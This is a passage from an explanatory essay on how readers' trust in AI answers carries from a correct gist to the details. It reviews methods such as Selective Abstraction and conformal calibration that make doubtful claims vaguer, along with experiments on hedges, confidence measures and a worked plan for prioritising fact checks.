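Showing the evidence for each claim separately may lower people's trust in a model without changing how much they rely on its answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that lists the claims in an answer about research papers, with the evidence for each. Twenty-six people used both this interface and an ordinary one. They trusted the model less when the claims were listed, by 0.44 standard deviations, but their reliance on its answers didn't change significantly. Time was short and several people edited the answers very little, so the result may not apply to people with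 more time.

### From one answer to another

Carry-over is a form of generalisation, and researchers have measured generalisation between separate questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples in which a person estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and then revised or kept the estimate.

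For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, learning whether an AI had answered one correctly did not change people's expectations about the other. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on the responses to predict when people would change their minds. The predicted chance of a change was 46% on average if the AI had got the first question wrong, and 32% if it had got it right. Difficulty also seemed to matter. A right answer to a basic question about colours was unlikely to change what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to.

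Most readers find the theme of a famous novel easy and its publication date hard. If they generalise within an answer as they do between questions, a correct theme should add little to their belief in the date, and a wrong theme should reduce that belief by more. That would count against the idea that a correct gist is what misleads people. But a theme and a date in the same paragraph have far more in common than two questions from different exams, so a correct theme could have a larger effect than these results suggest.

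Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people assume what is hard for a person is also hard for an AI, a tendency the paper calls human projection. In one experiment, 911 people predicted how ChatGPT would do on school mathematics problems, and 222 predicted how a randomly chosen person would do. For every ten-point rise in the share of people who got a problem wrong, the predictions fell by 6.5 points for the person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's actual results were unrelated to how hard people found the problems. After seeing ChatGPT's result on another problem, participants lowered their expectations most if it had failed an easy one and raised them most if it had solved a hard one.

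An exact date is hard for a person to remember, so projection should make readers somewhat warier of dates than of themes. But the wariness was only half as strong for ChatGPT as for a person. Even that was too much for the mathematics problems, where difficulty made no difference to ChatGPT's accuracy. It could well be too little for dates recalled from memory, which models get wrong more often than themes. Projection also implies that readers trust a model more after a correct obscure detail than after a correct theme. If they respond the same way to details that merely look correct, exact details could raise belief in everything around them, as the trivial details did for the witness.

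People can learn when to rely on an AI, but many don't learn it fully. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had people assign 60 problems of two labelled kinds to either a human or an AI, and told them each time whether their choice had succeeded. The AI got 66% of both kinds right, while humans got 78% of the easy kind and 23% of the hard kind. The best plan was therefore to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. At the end, 55% of participants chose that plan if the AI had a name and a human manner, and 73% did if the experimenters presented it as a "black box". Among participants who had the humanlike AI, 34% gave it every problem.

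*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from a different experiment. People expected an AI that was good at one thing to be good at others, and still expected this after seeing evidence against it. Readers of chatbot answers get much less feedback than participants in either experiment, so they are unlikely to learn to judge separately how far to trust dates and themes.

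### When a reader notices an error

Noticing an error should reduce carry-over, and most of the evidence supports this. Vafa and colleagues found that wrong answers changed people's expectations more than right ones did. Theta's answers lost support when they contradicted themselves.

Readers lose more trust in an AI when its mistakes look strange. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All of the answers were equally useless, but some were more understandable than others. If somebody asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than advice on brands of baby food. Trust fell after both kinds of mistake, but the drop was 75% larger after the strange ones. Afterwards, 39% of the people who had seen strange mistakes chose to receive a link to the chatbot,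 compared with 49% of those who had seen understandable ones.

By this standard, most errors of detail look harmless. A person might also get a date wrong by ten days, so a reader who notices that mistake may forgive it. Readers would find it much harder to forgive an answer that described a novel about whaling as a village romance. If readers react to answers as these parents did, their trust will depend mainly on the gist, and they will place too much trust in a model that gets the gist right but often gets details wrong.

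In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), an experiment with about 100 people, participants found a chatbot more trustworthy and more expert when it corrected its own mistake than when an expert or a webpage corrected it. Some participants took the chatbot's correction as a sign of honesty, which it may be, but correcting one date doesn't show that a model's other dates are right.

Readers are not good at noticing errors in chatbot answers. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated the accuracy of answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine before learning which were correct. Correct answers received an average rating of 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a correct answer would be rated higher than a wrong one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

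The overall effect on trust therefore depends on how often readers notice. Suppose that a correct gist adds 5 points to a reader's belief in each detail, and that noticing an error takes away 30 points from the details that remain. If n is the share of answers in which the reader notices an error, the average change in belief is

(1 − n) × 5 − n × 30 = 5 − 35n

which is zero when n is one in seven. A reader who notices errors less often than that ends up with more belief in the details than the details would have earned alone, even though each noticed error does six times as much damage as a correct gist does good. The numbers are invented, but researchers could measure all three in one experiment by planting a known number of errors and asking readers afterwards which ones they had seen.

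## Matching the answer and the checking to the level of detail

Readers seldom notice wrong details in an answer, so it helps to avoid or catch them before anyone relies on them. Model builders who know how accuracy changes with the level of detail can have the model give a decade when it would probably get the day wrong. Readers can use the same knowledge to spend their limited checking time on the claims most likely to be false. Both need to tell doubtful details from reliable ones, and models are only moderately helpful for that.

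### Coarsening instead of deleting

Goren and colleagues call their method Selective Abstraction. It makes the doubtful claims in a finished answer less specific instead of removing them. The model that wrote the answer also does the revising:

1. **Split.** The model breaks its answer into atomic claims.
2. **Ask for confidence.** It reads the whole list and gives each claim a short reason and a score from 0 to 100.
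3. **Write ladders.** For every claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a detail ladder and scores each rung. The prompt includes the original claim's score and tells the model that more general versions should score higher.
4. **Choose.** A program keeps the most specific version that scores above the threshold. If no version does, it drops the claim.
5. **Rebuild.** The model turns the chosen claims into continuous prose and adds nothing.

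Suppose the threshold is 85 and the model gives "born on July 24, 1897" a score of 60, "born in July 1897" a score of 70 and "born in 1897" a score of 88. The new text will give only the year.

Rebuilding an answer from the chosen claims seldom introduces new errors. Language models compared 500 rebuilt answers with the chosen claims and found 95.6% of the claims fully intact and 0.2% distorted. Making one claim less specific can also leave another unclear, for instance when a sentence refers to an event that the text no longer names. Goren and colleagues checked ten biographies by hand and found that only 4 of the 114 links between claims had become unclear.

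The extra steps take time. On ten biographies, gpt-oss-120b took 109 seconds for a plain answer, 231 seconds for one with more reasoning and 281 seconds for the full procedure. More reasoning only lowered the share of unsupported claims from 80.9% to 79.3%. Selective Abstraction with a threshold of 80 lowered it to 64.2% and kept about three quarters of the information.

### Accuracy against information

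Any answer can become more accurate by saying less, so a fair test has to track two quantities. Risk is the unsupported share of claims. Coverage is the information left in the new text as a share of the information in the original, based on how far each claim narrows the field. Raising the threshold step by step produces a series of texts, from the full original to a few safe remarks. Plotting the risk of each against its coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, and the area under it is

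AURC = ∫ R(φ) dφ

where R(φ) is the risk at coverage φ. A smaller area means fewer unsupported claims for the same amount of information.

Goren and colleagues compared coarsening with deleting every claim below the threshold. They used 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions from LongFact. The areas here are multiplied by 100:

| Model | Deleting, biographies | Coarsening, biographies | Reduction, biographies | Reduction, LongFact |
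|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.64 | 7.49 | 35.61% | 10.65% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.43 | 44.56 | 26.26% | 20.40% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.96 | 59.03 | 16.81% | 13.95% |
| Qwen3-30B | 46.99 | 40.31 | 14.22% | 11.25% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.90 | 41.09 | 10.47% | 9.93% |
| Average | 47.19 | 38.50 | 20.68% | 13.24% |

Coarsening did better for every model on both sets of questions. The reductions are relative, so 20.68% does not mean 20 fewer errors per hundred claims.

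Some of coarsening's advantage over deleting may come from measuring risk as the share of claims that are wrong. Suppose that deleting leaves five specific claims, each carrying 0.6 units of information, and coarsening leaves ten vaguer claims, each carrying 0.3. Both texts hold 3 units, but if each contains one error, the risk is 20% after deleting and 10% after coarsening. Weighting each claim by its information would show how much of the advantage remains.

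A simpler method, in which the model rewrote each doubtful claim as something it was sure of without using a ladder, did nearly as well. Selective Abstraction beat it by 7.13% on biographies and 8.28% on LongFact, with no clear difference for gpt-oss-120b on biographies. Working claim by claim seems to matter more than the ladder. Telling the model at the outset to match its level of detail to its uncertainty worked much less well. With the same amount of information retained, risk was 12 points higher on biographies and nearly 10 points higher on LongFact. With DRAG, adapted to long answers, it was 16 and 26 points higher.

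### One biography at three thresholds

The biography of George Cukor that gpt-oss-20b wrote illustrates these numbers. Cukor was born in New York on July 7, 1899 and died on January 24, 1983, aged 83.

| Threshold | Risk | Information kept | Birth | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.77% | 100% | August 4, 1899, in St. Paul | August 11, 1993, aged 94 |
| 75 | 38.24% | 68.16% | the 1890s, in St. Paul | August 11, 1993, aged 94 |
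| 98 | 16.67% | 17.92% | the 1890s | "an older adult" |

The first two percentages are consistent with 30 of 43 claims being unsupported and 13 of 34. If those are the real counts, the number of supported claims rose from 13 to 21 while the text got shorter, an increase that deleting claims could not produce.

The middle version also shows the method's main weakness. It replaced a date of birth that was wrong by a month with a vaguer one, but kept a date of death that was wrong by ten years, because the model was more confident about the second date. The false date stayed until the threshold reached 98, by which point much of the true detail was gone too. That version no longer mentions *The Philadelphia Story*, which Cukor did direct, and it includes the vague statement that "at the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult".

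### Widening an answer until a guarantee holds

A threshold of 75 or 98 doesn't tell anyone how many claims will be right. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, chose the level of detail so that a statistical guarantee holds. Their method builds on conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to work out how wide a set of possible answers has to be. For each question, it works as follows:

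1. Ask the model the same question 100 times and sort the replies into distinct answers.
2. Start a set with the most common answer and add the others, nearest in meaning first. If most replies date Brexit to 2020, then 2019 joins the set before 2016, even if 2016 was the more frequent reply.
3. Have a language model write a claim that covers every answer in the set and excludes the rest.
4. Stop when the set accounts for enough of the 100 replies.

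When asked where the singer Pepi Litman was born, the model most often answered Kyiv. The broader versions of that answer were "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine" and then the same phrase for Ukraine as a whole. DRAG also combines several replies, but it has no calibration step to determine how much disagreement the answer must cover.

To decide what counts as enough, Jiang and colleagues tried many cut-offs on half of the questions and kept those that passed a statistical test. The guarantee is

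P(error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

where ε is the highest error rate the user will accept and α is the chance that the calibration questions were misleading. It covers the average error rate on questions like those used for calibration. It doesn't cover any single answer, questions of a different kind, or how much an answer tells the reader. "Somewhere in Europe" counts as a success if it is true.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on SimpleQA with Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. Accuracy rose as the claims became broader. On the other half of the questions, it stayed within the guaranteed range and near its lower limit, so the method wasn't much more cautious than it had to be. But the error limits ran from 55% to 95%, and even the strictest guaranteed only that 45% of the answers would be right, which reflects how hard SimpleQA was for such a small model. They also report that the model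 scored higher than GPT-4o, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the 38.2% they cite for GPT-4o comes from marking that gives coarse answers no credit, whereas their own marking accepts them.

The guarantee also held on 4,289 questions people had typed into Google. When Jiang and colleagues simply told the model to be less specific, it tended to replace names with "someone" or "something" at every level of confidence they requested.

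They then trained the same small model on the rewritten answers and had it revise claims from biographies. Factual precision rose even though the training data contained no biographies, but some revisions were useless. At the lowest level of confidence, the model left Miguel Díaz's date of birth as May 8, 1994. At the next level it gave only the year, as it should. One level higher, it wrote that he was born on "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". The original date doesn't imply this, so it isn't a less specific version of the date, and it's hard to see how anyone could check it.

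Goren and colleagues choose the threshold for Selective Abstraction in a similar way. They take claims whose truth is known and, for each one, find the lowest threshold at which the chosen version is correct. They then pick a threshold high enough to cover the desired share of claims. Averaged over 500 runs on each set of questions, risk came close to the target. Thresholds calibrated on LongFact worked less well for biographies, though risk still broadly followed the target.

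A target for the average error rate, like any single score, can hide a high error rate among specific claims. An answer with 2 errors in 80 broad claims and 8 in 20 specific ones meets a 10% error target, although 40% of its specific claims are false. A builder who cares about dates and figures should calibrate on them separately from other claims, which takes more claims with known answers.

### Training a model to meet a target

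Both methods revise an answer after the model has written it. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, instead trained a model to write to a requested level of factuality from the start. They had Mistral-7B, another small model, write biographies of 500 people, and checked the claims against Wikipedia. If the share of claims that passed was below a target, they removed claims one at a time, starting with those the model was least confident in, until the share reached the target. GPT-4 then joined the remaining claims into prose. They repeated this for targets from 10% to 100% and used the resulting versions, several for most biographies, to train and tune the model.

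They tested it on 183 other people, with a request such as "Output information that you deem 90% confident". These are the shares of biographies that met each target:

| Method | 80% of claims right | 90% right | 100% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Target in the request, no training | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Target in the request, after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

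Stating a target did not help without training. After training, the model responded to the target but still missed it most of the time. The gain at 80% is about five biographies and could easily be chance.

In the last row, the model asked for 100% accuracy writes a biography with no errors 23.6% of the time. Those biographies also meet the 80% target, so somebody who wants 80% does better to ask for 100%. The model then meets the 80% target at least 23.6% of the time, compared with 18.7% when asked for 80%. It has apparently learned to write a short, safe text when asked for 100%, without learning much about the levels in between.

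Gong and colleagues measure how informative an answer is by counting its claims, so naming a century counts as much as giving a full date. Their training examples only remove claims and never make them less specific. An obvious next step would be to combine this kind of training with detail ladders, since the trained model writes its answer in one pass and avoids the delay of Selective Abstraction.

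### Confidence about the details

All three methods depend on the model being less confident when it is wrong. If it gives a false date a score of 99, Selective Abstraction keeps the date. If it gives the same false date in all 100 replies, Jiang and colleagues' method does not make the date less specific. In Gong and colleagues' training data, the check against Wikipedia catches such an error, but every claim with lower confidence, including the true ones, has to be removed before it. *SpanUQ* (2026), a paper on estimating uncertainty for short stretches of text, notes that measures based on agreement between replies show the least uncertainty on these repeated errors.

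Researchers test confidence measures with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right claim scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect measure. For biographies by gpt-oss-120b, Goren and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.74 for scores that the model stated in words and 0.69 for the best measure based on the probabilities of the words it had produced. A third measure, the probability that the model answers "True" when asked whether a claim is true, reached 0.35, which is worse than guessing. Gong and colleagues used this third measure to decide which claims to remove. It may work better for Mistral-7B, but a better measure could well have improved their results.

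*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* compares a much wider range of measures on five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions concern people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. The best measure's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.80, depending on the model and the questions. One of the simplest measures, which was also among the best, has the model answer the same question ten more times, uses a small program to estimate how far each new answer implies the claim, and averages the estimates. Using more than five extra answers barely improved performance.

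Stated confidence did worse than this. Goren and colleagues found it the best of the three measures they considered, but all three need only a single answer, so the findings are compatible.

Another approach turns each claim into a question and checks whether the model answers it consistently. It did badly, partly because it doesn't suit broad claims. For example, "Katherine Ryan was an actor" becomes "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but she has also been a comedian, a writer and a presenter. The model can give a different true answer each time, which makes the original claim look doubtful even though it is true.

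Even a moderately good measure of confidence can raise accuracy a good deal. Removing the half of the claims with the lowest confidence raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies from 72% to about 90%. But about 27 of every 50 deleted claims were also true, since 72 of every 100 original claims were true and only about 45 of those remained. Making the low-confidence claims less specific instead of deleting them would save some of that information.

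Most of the scores are also unreliable as probabilities. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was rarely below 10 points, so a builder can't assume that claims scored at 90 are right 90% of the time.

A respectable AUROC can even come from a measure that is useless for details. Suppose a model makes 100 broad claims, 95 of them right, and 100 specific claims, 60 of them right. It gives every broad claim a score of 95 and every specific claim a score of 70. A right claim then outranks a wrong one only when the right one is broad and the wrong one specific, and ties count as half:

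outranks: 95/155 × 40/45 ≈ 0.54
ties: ½ × (95/155 × 5/45 + 60/155 × 40/45) ≈ 0.21

The AUROC is 0.75, about what Goren and colleagues measured, yet the scores can't distinguish right dates from wrong ones. They only reflect average accuracy at each level of detail. The main published figures combine claims from all levels, so they can't rule this out. Calculating the AUROC for full dates alone would show whether the scores distinguish right dates from wrong ones.

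### Whether vaguer answers are worth having

An answer that avoids errors by saying little may not help the person who asked. Someone who needs a date of birth for a form, for example, can't use "the 1890s".

Goren and colleagues tested this with 100 pairs of answers, one plain and one coarsened in each. GPT-5.6 Sol judged each pair three times without knowing which answer was which. It was told to take the position of the person asking and to weigh correctness and information together.

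| Model that wrote the answers | Coarsened preferred | Tie | Plain preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| All | 58 | 21 | 21 |

The total favours coarsening, but GPT-5.2, the strongest model, is the exception. Many of its plain answers were about as correct as the coarsened ones and contained more detail, so coarsening removed good details for little gain. Twenty pairs is a small sample, though a split of 12 to 3 would be unusual if the judge had no preference. Models released since GPT-5.2 probably need even less coarsening, at least on well-known subjects.

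The judge could look up facts on the web, which most readers don't do. A person agreed with the judge on 25 of 30 pairs, but that person was also comparing two versions side by side. Someone who sees only one answer can't tell that its exact dates are wrong, and may well like it more for having them. The test therefore measures which answer would serve an informed reader better, not which one people would like more.

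Builders can respond to the objection by making only the unreliable details less specific. If the profile shows that a model gets birthplaces right 95% of the time and dates of obscure people 40% of the time, only the dates need to be less specific. The level of detail should also depend on the question. A general biography loses little by saying "in the 1890s", but someone who asks for the exact date should get either the date, marked as uncertain, or a plain statement that the model can't supply it reliably.

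### Telling readers what is in doubt

Marking a detail as uncertain keeps the information and lets the reader decide whether to rely on it. How well this works depends on how readers respond. In an early experiment, Kim, Liao and colleagues (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most of them saw answers from a fictional search engine, four of them right and four wrong. For two of the groups, half of the answers began with a hedge.

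| | No hedges | "I'm not sure, but" | "It's not clear, but" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Willing to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | not asked |

First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy by 9 points, but also made people less willing to use the system. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects on agreement and accuracy, and these could be due to chance.

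Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. People who saw the first-person hedges were correct about as often on hedged answers (75.7%) as on unhedged ones (73.6%). The hedges seem to have made them more careful in general, which was bound to help when half of the answers were wrong. With a system that is right 95% of the time, random hedges could easily do harm by making people reject correct answers. A hedge at the start of an answer also can't show which detail is in doubt.

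Marking individual words is more precise, but it doesn't seem to work better. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical questions with answers by GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty, one saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, one saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and one saw doubtful words shaded in red. Shading the words increased agreement with the AI. Scoring the steps made people less likely to search the web or open the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved people's accuracy.

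A likely reason is that people take unmarked text as approved. *SpanUQ* warns of this and recommends that designers avoid any display that implies somebody has verified the unmarked text. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because each display also used a different way of estimating uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately left the estimates unchanged, including cases where the model was confident and wrong. This is realistic, but it means that some marks were in the wrong places.

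*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from pictures. The experiment tested a standing warning, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in some settings, but they generally didn't help people rely on the AI when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. Some people became more confident after a bad decision.

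### A plan for checking

Asking people to look for doubtful passages may work better than warning them. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to read long answers on subjects that most people recognise but few know in detail, and to highlight anything that seemed doubtful. Highly specific details often made the readers suspicious, as did passages crowded with details. In ordinary reading, people tend to take an exact figure as a sign of knowledge, so being asked to look for problems may change how they interpret it.

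Mei and colleagues then built a system that ranks doubtful passages by priority, explains each doubt and suggests what to do. Eighteen people used it to verify answers with a limited number of checks. They checked more efficiently, made better choices about what to check and felt the task took less work than with a display of confidence alone. The sample is small, and because the system combines several features, the benefit of the ranking itself is unknown.

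A reader can make such a ranking without special software:

priority = chance of error × cost of error ÷ minutes to check

The top half of the fraction is the loss to expect from leaving a claim unchecked, so the result is the loss avoided per minute. Suppose a librarian has ten minutes to check an AI-written exhibition panel on *Moby-Dick*. All the numbers here are invented, and the costs stand for corrections and embarrassment:

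| Claim | Chance of error | Cost of error | Minutes | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation with a page number | 50% | $60 | 6 | 5.0 |
| Full date of publication, in the text | 30% | $20 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Year of publication, in the heading | 5% | $40 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Author's birthplace | 10% | $20 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Outline of the plot | 2% | $100 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Size of the first printing | 40% | $20 | 20 | 0.4 |

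The first four checks take exactly ten minutes and, if each catches any error, remove $40 of the $50 expected loss. Checking the plot first, then the year, the birthplace and the full date, would take nine minutes and remove $12. Starting with the claims most likely to be wrong would mean checking the quotation and then the first printing, which takes longer than the time available.

Which claims to check first depends on more than how specific they are. The size of the printing is an exact figure and quite likely to be wrong, but it matters too little to justify the time needed to check it. An error in the plot would do the most harm, but it is very unlikely, and a librarian who has read the novel needs no time to check the plot.

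The chance of error for each claim should come from an accuracy profile for that kind of fact, and should be raised if the subject is obscure. A model's stated confidence can adjust this estimate but shouldn't replace it, since that confidence may be high for the errors that matter. Rough figures are usually good enough. If the chance of a wrong quotation were 25% instead of 50%, the quotation's priority would fall to 2.5, below that of the full date, but the librarian would still check the same four claims.

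One source is often enough to check several claims. For example, the record that confirms the full date also confirms the year, which saves a minute. To check the quotation, the librarian can follow the same steps, in the same order, as for a reference.

Nobody has time to look up the remaining detail, the size of the first printing. The librarian can leave it out or, if a rough figure is enough for the panel, replace the exact number with "a few thousand copies", as in Selective Abstraction.
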